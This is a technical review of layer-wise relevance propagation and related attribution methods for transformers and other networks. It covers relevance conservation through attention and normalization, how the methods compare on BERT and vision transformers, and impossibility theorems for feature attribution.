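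The bounds do show a drawback of a larger β, since even with β = 1 the limit on the positive scores grows fourfold with each layer. Sixt and colleagues had noticed that α = 5 and β = 4, the setting that converged less on VGG-16, also gave noisier heatmaps. In a supplement, Binder and colleagues tested different values of β on three image classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, removing the highest-scoring regions first. When β was too high, the heatmaps were worse at identifying the regions that the prediction depended on.

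## Transformers: attention, normalization and the order of multiplication

The propagation rules so far divide relevance at neurons that add up their inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, also multiply and divide activations by other activations. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector. In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with weights computed from those vectors. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's features from each one and divides by their standard deviation. It recomputes these two statistics for every input, so canonization can't merge it into a neighbouring layer as it does with batch normalization.

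### Why normalization blocks relevance

Leaving aside a learned scale and shift, layer normalization computes

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(Var + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, multiplying all the x_i by a positive number t leaves every y_i unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. Such a function is homogeneous of degree zero, and Euler's theorem then gives

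Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = 0

for any output f that depends on the x_i only through the normalized values. Gradient×input scores therefore sum to zero below the layer, however much relevance arrives from above.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the formula with ε included:

Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var / (Var + ε)) · Σ_i R(y_i)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, about one part in 100,000 gets through.

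If a token has the features (3, 3, 1, 1), their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalized values are (1, 1, −1, −1). When the output is the first normalized value, its derivatives with respect to the four features are 1/2, −1/2, 0 and 0. Gradient×input gives (3/2, −3/2, 0, 0), which sums to 0 although the output is 1.

The input relevance scores of a whole transformer usually do not sum to zero, because skip connections carry some relevance around the normalization and biases in the layers before it also contribute. For example, if a linear layer h = Wx + b feeds the normalization, the input scores sum to −Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂h_k, which can have the opposite sign from the output.

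### Why attention changes the total

For one receiving token, an attention layer computes

y = Σ_i p_i x_i,  p_i = exp(q_i) / Σ_i' exp(q_i')

The matching score q_i is a scaled product of a query vector, computed from the receiving token, and a key vector, computed from token i. The softmax turns the scores into weights p_i that sum to 1. Another matrix, which acts as an ordinary linear layer, turns the averaged vectors into what attention papers call values.

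Suppose someone multiplies all the token vectors by t. The average grows by the factor t, but the matching scores grow by t², because both of their factors grow. The weights therefore shift toward the tokens with the highest scores. Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives the total relevance that gradient×input assigns to the tokens and the query together:

Σ R(inputs) = R(y) + 2 · Cov(q, x) · ∂f/∂y

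Here Cov is the covariance between scores and token vectors under the weights p_i. Ali and colleagues prove this equation for centred inputs. The extra term is zero only in special cases, because the network computes the scores from the same token vectors.

A small example has two tokens with one feature each, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and a query of ln 3, about 1.10. The matching scores are 1.10 and 0, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the output is 0.75. Gradient×input assigns 0.96 to x1 and 0.21 to the query. These sum to 1.16, about one and a half times the output.

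### Holding the multipliers fixed

Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), the repair that Ali and colleagues propose, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Both layers are then linear, and LRP-0 applies. The rule for attention is

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i p_ij / Σ_i' x_i' p_i'j) · R(y_j)

where p_ij is the weight of token i in the average for token j. For layer normalization over N values, the rule is

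R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_i' x_i' (δ_i'j − 1/N)) · R(y_j)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation cancels. In the example with four features, the scores become (9/4, −3/4, −1/4, −1/4), which sum to the output of 1.

In software, this takes a few extra commands that exclude the two multipliers from differentiation. The user then runs ordinary gradient×input.

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output for two transformers, one trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and one trained to classify handwritten digits. CP-LRP sums followed the output closely, with small deviations that probably came from biases. On the digits, the gradient×input sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

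They also tested the rankings on nine datasets by adding features to an empty input in order of relevance and averaging the probability of the correct class along the way. CP-LRP scored highest on all nine. On SST-2 it scored 0.908, against 0.847 for gradient×input. Fixing only the normalization gave 0.907 and fixing only the attention weights gave 0.855, so nearly all the gain came from fixing the normalization.

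On the digits, CP-LRP scored 0.948 and gradient×input scored 0.942. Gradient×input thus ranked the features nearly as well as CP-LRP, which conserved relevance, even though its own total attribution ran almost opposite to the output.

One weakness of the normalization rule is that its scores change when a constant is added to all the inputs, even though the output of layer normalization stays the same. If the features are (13, 13, 11, 11) instead of (3, 3, 1, 1), the normalized values are the same, but the scores change from (9/4, −3/4, −1/4, −1/4) to (39/4, −13/4, −11/4, −11/4), which still sum to 1. LRP-0 has the same dependence on the zero point when the pixels are shifted, but here it occurs inside the network.

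CP-LRP also assigns no relevance to the query. In the attention example, x1 receives the full 0.75, even though the query affects the output. If the query were zero, the weights would be equal and the output would fall to 0.5. CP-LRP explains what a token contributed given its attention weight, but not why it had that weight.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and LRP-0 treats this addition like any other neuron. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida et al.) instead divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms. If the terms are 3 and −1 and the relevance is 2, LRP-0 assigns them 3 and −1, while the paper's rule assigns them 3/2 and 1/2. Both rules conserve relevance, but the paper's rule gives positive relevance to the term that reduced the sum.

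### Splitting every product

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP avoids the nonlinear operations instead of explaining them. Their method sends relevance through the attention weights as well. When a layer multiplies attention weights A by values V and adds up the products to get O, each weight and each value receives half the relevance of their product:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji V_ip / 2·O_jp) · R(O_jp),  R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji V_ip / 2·O_jp) · R(O_jp)

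The index p runs over the features of a token, and a small stabilizer keeps the denominator away from zero. The same rule splits the relevance of a matching score between its query and key.

For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion, as in Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD). Around a reference point, each output of a layer is approximately

f_j(x) = Σ_i J_ji x_i + b̃_j

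where J_ji is the derivative of output j with respect to input i, and b̃_j collects everything that no single input accounts for. Input i receives J_ji x_i · R_j / f_j, and b̃_j absorbs the rest. Inserting the derivatives of the softmax at the actual input gives

R(q_i) = q_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_i' R(p_i'))

Layer normalization passes each feature's relevance to the same feature below. In the example with (3, 3, 1, 1), the first feature receives a relevance of 1 and the others receive 0, and adding 10 to every feature changes nothing.

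In the attention example, the value of x1 and its attention weight each receive 0.375. Of the weight's 0.375, the softmax rule passes only 0.10 to the matching score, and x1 and the query each receive half of that 0.10. The remaining 0.27 stays in the term b̃. The table compares the results with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one feature is removed (here, set to zero).

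| Method | x1 | x2 | Query | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient×input | 0.96 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| CP-LRP | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.43 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the bias term technically violates conservation, and note that Bach and colleagues counted biases as extra neurons. But b̃ is the remainder of an approximation and, unlike a trained bias, changes with every input. If all the matching scores are equal, the formula passes on zero total relevance, as a normalization does under gradient×input.

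Much of the relevance can be lost. Nishankar and colleagues, whose method HiLRP extends LRP to further kinds of vision transformer, found that 29% of the relevance remained when they used the softmax rule and 82% when they held the attention weights fixed. The softmax rule still located objects better on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer.

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than earlier methods on vision transformers and several language models, including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. Fixed attention weights did better than ordinary gradients in a comparison that measured agreement with object outlines. *Playing the Network Backward* adapts the αβ rule to ViT-B/16 with fixed attention weights, and its score fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when ordinary gradients passed through the attention blocks instead. That experiment did not test the AttnLRP rules, which halve the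 gradient at each product.

### Two ways to multiply three numbers

Halving creates a new problem when a network multiplies more than two quantities. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, which a network can compute in two ways.

In (2 · 3) · 4, the last multiplication is 6 · 4, and each factor receives 12. The 12 assigned to the 6 then splits equally between 2 and 3, so the attribution is (6, 6, 12).

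In 2 · (3 · 4), the last multiplication has the factors 2 and 3 · 4, and each receives half of the output, 24. The 12 assigned to 3 · 4 then splits equally between 3 and 4, so the attribution is (12, 6, 6).

The two networks compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues showed the same failure with ReLU networks, but their example needed biases, at least for LRP-0. The two networks here have neither biases nor activation functions.

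| Method | (2 · 3) · 4 | 2 · (3 · 4) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split (AttnLRP) | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 | 24 |
| Last factor as value, others fixed | 0, 0, 24 | 0, 0, 24 | 24 |
| Gradient×input | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from the origin | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 72 |

Gradient×input is invariant to how a product of three factors is grouped, but its scores sum to three times the output because the product is homogeneous of degree three. The equal split corrects the total by halving the gradient at each multiplication. The gradient is halved once for the factor that enters last and twice for the other two, so the scores depend on the grouping. CP-LRP avoids this by holding all but one factor fixed, but someone must decide which factor counts as the value, and the others receive zero relevance.

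Integrated gradients satisfies both properties here. A propagation rule could too if it treated the whole product as one operation and gave each factor a third of the relevance. You et al. suggest a similar remedy for transformers, in which the user would canonize a larger attention block before explaining it, but they have not developed it.

The order of multiplication affects how relevance is distributed in linear attention, a variant without the softmax. Its output is a product of query, key and value matrices, which can be computed as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). The first order assigns half the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, while the second assigns half to the queries.

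You et al. trained such a network to 85% accuracy on handwritten digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, then ran the same weights with both orders of multiplication. The average correlation between the two versions' attributions was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1.0 for integrated gradients.

Neither method agreed well with leave-one-out scores. The correlation was 0.07 for AttnLRP in one version and −0.07 in the other, and −0.37 for integrated gradients in both. Integrated gradients was a poor approximation of leave-one-out scores even though it is independent of the implementation. The signs of these correlations are less certain than their sizes, because the researchers first divided each map by its sum, which flips the sign of every score in a map with a negative total.

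Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so a programmer can't regroup them. You et al. suggest that it may still violate implementation invariance, but their experiment does not test this.

### Comparing the two methods on BERT

You et al. also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. On the short texts of the SST dataset, the correlation with these leave-one-out scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25.

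They attribute the gap on SST mainly to the softmax rule. When the matching scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal, and the slope of the softmax at that point is a poor guide to what would happen if a token were removed. However, the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because CP-LRP omits the softmax rule and also gives the values all the relevance instead of half.

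A second test ranked the methods differently. The researchers removed tokens in order of relevance, once from lowest to highest and once from highest to lowest, and measured the difference between the two effects on the output. A larger difference means the attribution separates important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal test | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal test |
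| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST. Both beat the leave-one-out scores there, and by a factor of two on IMDB. Removing one word from a long review may change little if other words express the same opinion, whereas the removal test takes out many words together. A low correlation with leave-one-out scores therefore does not prove that an attribution is poor.

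The difference of 0.04 on SST is also smaller than the effect of changing the attention rule in a single layer. You et al. replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some layers. Doing this in all layers except the first gave 0.98 in the removal test, and including the first layer reduced this to 0.79. A ranking of the two methods by this test could easily change with the model or the data.

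Switching in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out scores from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching in all layers. Switching in layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29. On IMDB, switching in the later layers produced no comparable gain.

You et al. acknowledge that they studied only one language model and a small linear-attention network, and did not compare all available propagation rules. They also note that masking a token produces an input unlike the training data, so the leave-one-out scores may partly reflect the model's reaction to unusual text.

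### Relevance assigned to positions

Attention takes no account of word order unless the network adds information about it. Many transformers do so by adding a vector P_i for position i to the vector E_i for the token at that position. The first layer then receives z_i = E_i + P_i. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier methods report only the relevance of E_i and lose the rest. They propose to compute the missing part with LRP-ε, feature by feature:

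R(P_i) = P_i / (E_i + P_i + ε) · R(z_i)

In DeiT, an image classifier, the positions held 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the relevance in the tiny, small and base versions.

Bakish and colleagues say that omitting the position vectors' relevance violates conservation. A position vector works like a bias, since it is a trained constant that the network adds regardless of the token. As with other biases, whether its share is missing depends on how relevance is accounted for. Unlike most biases, a position vector belongs to a particular place in the text or image, so a heatmap can show its relevance there.

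Other models add position information inside the attention layers. Rotary encoding, which the LLaMA models use, rotates each query and key vector by angles that depend on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat this as a product of a rotation matrix and a vector. They apply the equal split from AttnLRP, so the rotation at a given position receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. ALiBi instead adds a term to each matching score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The relevance then splits first between the score and the added term, and then between the two positions.

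In a two-token model where all the query, key and value weights are zero and the values consist of a constant bias, only the ALiBi terms determine the attention. The usual rules assign zero relevance to both tokens. This is correct for the tokens' content, because changing it would not affect the output, but the heatmap does not show that position mattered.

Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance for encodings inside the attention layers. The proof assumes that the rest of the backward pass also conserves relevance, but some is lost at the softmax. Their final step also breaks conservation because it sums only the positive scores across layers. They report that collecting positional relevance separately in each layer, with only positive contributions, improved the rankings.

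The full method did better than AttnLRP in most tests. On LLaMa-2 7B, trained to classify IMDB reviews, it raised the score for adding tokens in order of relevance from 0.779 to 0.796. On the three sizes of DeiT, its heatmaps matched object outlines slightly better, with pixel accuracy rising from 72.2% to 72.7% on the base model and from 74.8% to 76.6% on the tiny one. But when the researchers removed the highest-scoring patches first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons.

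Heatmaps of positional relevance alone did almost as well as AttnLRP, scoring 0.771 on LLaMa-2. This result does not show how much the words' positions mattered, though Bakish and colleagues take it as a sign that positions carry much of the signal. The formulas divide relevance that already depends on the tokens' content. For example, a rotation's share comes from the relevance of the query and key it rotates. A positional heatmap can therefore mark the right words because of what those words are.

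### Good localization with a total of zero

Many newer vision transformers reduce image resolution in stages. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, while EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention. AttnLRP has no published rules for some of these operations, so Nishankar and colleagues tested an extension that uses ordinary gradients wherever a rule is missing.

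They divided the sum of the input relevances by the explained logit, so a value of 1 means exact conservation. They also recorded how often the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object (the Pointing Game). The table gives both results for 100 images, along with those of HiLRP.

| Network | Extended AttnLRP, pointing | Extended AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, pointing | HiLRP, sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
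| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

On four networks, the extended method's total relevance collapsed to zero, as expected from the argument about homogeneous functions when a normalization has no rule. On Swin, the total was three times the correct value. The highest pixel in the heatmap still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of cases, since its position can be right even when the total is wrong. On Swin, the extended method scored slightly better than HiLRP on this test.

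Such an error can come from a software detail. Nishankar and colleagues found that the library they used defines several variants of layer normalization, and that some of them bypass a rule installed for the general type without producing an error message. Their code therefore stops if any layer normalization runs without its rule.

HiLRP avoids deriving a new rule for every architecture by reducing the layers to four kinds of operation:

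- Linear maps, including convolutions and the merging of patches, use the γ rule with γ = 0.25.
- Products of two activations hold one factor fixed, as in CP-LRP.
- Normalizations and gates hold the denominator or the gate fixed.
- Operations that only move values around, such as cutting an image into windows, copy the relevance along with the values.

If each operation conserves relevance, any network built from these operations does too, by the same argument that extends conservation from one neuron to a whole ReLU network. Adding a fifth kind of operation requires one new rule and no changes to the existing ones. For example, MobileViT-v2 normalizes over the whole image at once, and HiLRP does not yet have a satisfactory rule for that.

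The measured sums fall well short of this ideal. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the logit does not reach the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues describe conservation as exact for tokens and approximate for pixels, and attribute the difference to the γ rule in the first layers. But the rule as printed leaves the bias out of its denominator, so its shares should add up almost exactly. The loss may instead come from how the software treats biases. HiLRP's total is at least neither zero nor inflated, but reading its pixel scores as portions of the logit would be wrong by a factor of about eight on that network.

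Nishankar and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with Shapley values estimated for segments of 50 images. HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. The correlations for integrated gradients were 0.19, 0.28 and 0.28. The published comparison does not include the extended AttnLRP, so it does not show whether restoring the total also improves the ranking of the image regions.

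The Pointing Game is easy on these pictures because the objects are large and near the centre. On two related measures of localization, a blurred spot in the middle of the frame, the same for every picture, did better than every attribution method.

### Explanations that move with the picture

If a dog in an image is moved 20 pixels to the right and the classifier's output stays the same, we would expect the heatmap to move 20 pixels to the right too. This property, called equivariance, concerns the position of objects in the image, unlike input shift invariance, which concerns the numbers that encode brightness.

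Nishankar and colleagues prove that HiLRP is equivariant under two conditions. Moving the image must move the activations in every layer correspondingly, without otherwise changing them, and the logit must stay the same. The backward pass then works with the same numbers in new places, so the relevance moves with them:

R(πx) = π R(x)

where π stands for the movement.

These conditions account for most of the equivariance. Differentiating f(πx) = f(x) shows that gradient×input is also equivariant whenever the logit is the same for every image and its moved copy. Deployed networks rarely meet the conditions exactly. For example, Swin's windows are seven tokens wide and stay in place when the picture moves, and its merging layers combine patches in pairs, so a moved object may fall into different groups.

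In practice, equivariance is only approximate. When Nishankar and colleagues moved images by whole windows on Swin-T, the activations changed by about 7%. After realignment, HiLRP's heatmaps for the original and moved images had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, pursue the same aim by averaging. Their method, also called DAVE, first writes each transformer layer as a matrix that depends on the input, applied to that input:

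F(X) = L(X)·X + B

The product rule splits the layer's derivative into L(X) itself and a second term for how L(X) changes with X. DAVE drops the second term, which Wróbel and colleagues consider less stable. For attention and normalization, this amounts to holding the multipliers fixed, as in CP-LRP. In the earlier attention example, the derivative with respect to x1 is 0.96, of which 0.75 comes from the first term and 0.21 from the second.

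The remaining heatmaps still show a grid, because the network cuts every image into patches at the same places. DAVE therefore rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes the matrix for the whole network and rotates the result back. It averages 50 such results and multiplies the average by the original image:

DAVE(X) = E[τ⁻¹(W(τ(X + noise)))] ⊙ X

Here τ is the rotation, W gives the network's combined matrix for an input, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. Evidence that turns with the picture lines up again after the reverse rotation, so it remains in the average. The grid stays fixed while the picture turns, so the reverse rotations leave it at 50 different angles and averaging blurs it out. Averaging over all rotations would make DAVE exactly equivariant to rotation, but with its restricted range it is only approximately equivariant. Larger rotations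 would change the prediction too much for the average to explain the original one.

Wróbel and colleagues compared DAVE with AttnLRP and five other methods on DeiT-III-B/16, another image transformer. DAVE scored 65.8% in a version of the pointing test, and AttnLRP came second with 53.8%. The margin was smaller on ViT-B/16, at 60.2% against 58.4%. They also measured the share of total relevance inside the object's box, and on ViT-B/16 an older transformer method did better, with 80.8% against 78.6%.

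Because of the averaging, DAVE needs 50 backward passes, compared with one for CP-LRP. The averaging also means that DAVE no longer guarantees exact conservation, because the averaged matrix comes from 50 altered images, and multiplying it by the original image need not reproduce the original logit.

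## What a failed property means for an explanation

No LRP rule discussed so far has all four properties on every network, yet many of the heatmaps mark the right object. Some researchers treat the properties as conditions that every explanation must meet. Many LRP developers think the network's structure should affect the explanation, because LRP explains how the network computes its output. They choose rules by experiment. Other researchers doubt that formal properties can settle which method to use, and several recent theorems support this doubt.

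### Properties as necessary conditions

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a method that treats equivalent networks differently may be responding to "unimportant aspects of the models". *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends integrated gradients to pairs of features, applies the same argument to a method that detects interactions from a network's first layer. Equivalent networks can have very different first layers, so the method's scores may describe the network's structure rather than its function. Kindermans and colleagues make a similar argument about constant shifts of the input. Sixt and colleagues argue conversely that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully.

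These arguments show that the properties are necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Splitting the output equally among all pixels, the earlier example of empty conservation, has three of the four properties: it conserves the output, is unaffected by a constant shift, and gives the same result for equivalent networks. But it explains nothing, because every pixel gets the same share whatever its effect on the output.

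Disagreement between two methods that both satisfy the axiom is a harder case for this view. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores are both implementation invariant, but they agreed poorly in the linear-attention experiment by You and colleagues, and the axiom gives no basis for deciding which to trust.

Sarpong and Commey use the function x1·x2 at (1, 1) to show how two methods can disagree without either being wrong. With the origin as reference point, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both leave-one-out scores are 1. Integrated gradients divides the joint effect between the features, whereas leave-one-out counts it twice. With (1, 0) as reference point, integrated gradients and replacing one feature at a time by its reference value both give (0, 1).

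Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the reference point and what it means to remove a feature. Someone who recommends a method for its axioms therefore also has to say which question it answers.

For some questions, a standard property is unwanted. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) deliberately drop the requirement that an input with no effect on the function's output gets a score of zero. Their method can credit a protein that regulates a gene even if the network's output depends only on the gene's activity. That score describes the biology behind the data, unlike the score that the z+ rule gave to an unused input, which described nothing outside the network.

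### Explaining the computation

According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), propagation methods "integrate the internal structure of the model into the explanation process". Pahde and colleagues likewise describe LRP as message passing, which the network's structure affects by design. On this view, two networks that compute the same output in different ways may warrant different explanations. The choice of rules then becomes a practical matter, and *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* discusses how to choose them layer by layer to produce high-quality explanations.

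But LRP's developers also describe it as explaining a function. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) defines LRP as a decomposition of the function's output in terms of the input variables, and says many applications have validated the method. The two descriptions conflict when networks that compute the same function receive different heatmaps.

The networks for max(x1, x2) suit the computational view well. Network B, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2), starts from x2 and adds the amount by which x1 exceeds it. At (2, 1), the z+ attribution of (1, 1) matches this computation fairly well. Network C starts from x1 and adds nothing at this input, which fits its attribution of (2, 0).

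Merging a batch normalization layer doesn't create a new route in this sense, because the merged layer computes the same sum as the separate layers, with some of the multiplication done in advance. But merging can move all the z+ relevance from one input to another. Anyone who defends both heatmaps as explanations of the computation would have to identify a difference between the computations that the heatmaps reveal, and it is hard to see one. Pahde and colleagues accept that implementation invariance is desirable from a functional perspective and offer canonization as the remedy.

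Anyone who canonizes a network then has to justify preferring one form of it. In the batch-normalization example, the merged form looked right because raising x2 raised the output, which is a fact about the function. Merging does not always do better in experiments, as the EfficientNet results with the αβ rule showed. A defender of the computational view should say in advance which rewritings count as the same computation, to avoid choosing whichever form gives the nicer heatmap. Rescaling a neuron, duplicating it and merging neighbouring linear layers are reasonable candidates.

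The layer that Rao and colleagues inserted into VGG19 is a harder test because it changes the computation. An accurate account of the altered network would include both added sums and show that they cancel. The z+ rule includes only the positive sum, so it fails even as a description of the computation.

Experiments are also less decisive than this view needs. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and others, who found that several popular faithfulness scores agree only weakly. The method that one score ranks highest is often the lowest under another. Two other tests they describe avoid some of the usual problems:

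- Hooker and others mask the highest-scoring pixels, train a new network on the masked images and compare its loss of accuracy with the loss after random masking. This prevents unfamiliar images from causing the loss, but the test no longer examines the original network.
- Bastings and others plant a known shortcut in text data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. Here the right answer is known, at least for that shortcut.

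A test also loses value as evidence once someone has used it to choose the rule. If a user tunes γ until a heatmap scores well on the pixel-deletion test, that score is no longer an independent check.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's score reveals how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising the feature would raise the output. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

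- Completeness: for every model, input and distribution of reference points, the scores sum to the output minus the average output over the reference points.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both. The theorem also assumes that some reference points lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible models include functions with any chosen behaviour inside it and a piecewise linear form elsewhere. Then every test that uses only the scores satisfies

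specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that is absent. Both are measured for the least favourable model. Random guessing already reaches the limit on how high the two can be together, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

One feature is enough to show why. Take the reference point 0 and compare two functions at x = 1:

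f(x) = x,  g(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.8)

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the reference point and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in each case. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. The general proof also changes a function outside the neighbourhood so that the score takes a chosen value, and uses linearity to extend the argument to many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as depending on the function, the reference points and the input. The z+ and αβ rules also depend on the implementation, so the theorem does not formally cover them. LRP-0 with biases counted depends only on the function in a ReLU network, but it is not complete if the network has biases. It distinguishes f from g because it gives x a score of 1 for f and −1 for g, where the bias receives 2. In a bias-free network, LRP-0 is complete relative to the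 origin, but such networks are linear along every line from the origin and lack the bends that the proof requires.

The idea behind the proof also applies to other LRP rules. In the network for g, any rule that passes the full output to the inputs must give x a score of 1, because no other input can receive any of it. The z+ rule and LRP-0 with biases left out both pass on the full output. In this example, conservation alone prevents the score from showing the direction of x's effect.

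By contrast, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. They also study the functions a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For complete and linear methods, they state that the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. But their proof needs reference points that average zero, which the stated conditions do not require. With n = 2 and a single reference point at 0.9, which those conditions allow, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time.

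Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and the other was to predict whether changing the feature would affect the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. The experiments did not include LRP.

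A defender of LRP can reply that it was never meant for such tasks. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* says that LRP explains a function's output, not its local variation. As in the investment example, someone can know where a total came from without knowing where to put the next dollar. The reply is sound, but it also limits what a user may conclude from a heatmap. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of survival. For such questions, they recommend changing the features and running the model again. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a relevant effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change.

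They also mention a result by Fokkema and others that is relevant to the continuity of DTD. Near a decision boundary, the useful change to a feature may switch from an increase to a decrease. A continuous score must then be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates neither change.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the standard axioms force methods to give similar results. They assume completeness relative to one fixed reference point x′, a score of zero for features that never affect the function, and linearity for all weighted sums of functions. For a twice-differentiable function f and any point x₀, these assumptions give

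φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

where φ is the attribution and R is the part of f that a first-order expansion around x₀ leaves out. The first term is gradient×input, measured from x′ and with the gradient taken at x₀.

Bounding the second term also requires the assumption that a change in the function's values changes the attribution by at most L times as much. With d features between 0 and 1, the size of the term is then at most L·d·M/2, where M is the function's greatest curvature. Methods that meet all the conditions must therefore agree closely on functions that are nearly linear.

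The bound applies to fewer methods than it appears to, because integrated gradients does not meet the extra condition. For example, the function 0.001·sin(k·(x1 − x2)) never exceeds 0.001 in size, but at (1, 1), with the origin as reference point, integrated gradients assigns scores of 0.001·k and −0.001·k, which grow in size without limit as k increases. ReLU networks also have corners where the second derivative does not exist. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing these corners, but M grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original, so the bound becomes useless. The result does not cover the z+ rule, because that rule depends on the implementation and can give an unused feature a positive score.

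They propose keeping only linearity and building attributions from simple step functions. In their introductory example, the score of x1 is the average output over all values of x2, with x1 held at its actual value. For the function f(x1, x2) = x1 at (1, 1), this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 1/2. The discarded axioms were meant to exclude scores like the one for x2, which has no effect on the output.

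Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking reflects the model, a stable one survives retraining with a new random seed, and a complete one orders every pair of features. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to conservation. The core theorem, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean, assumes that equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders. Any fixed ranking must then contradict one of the models.

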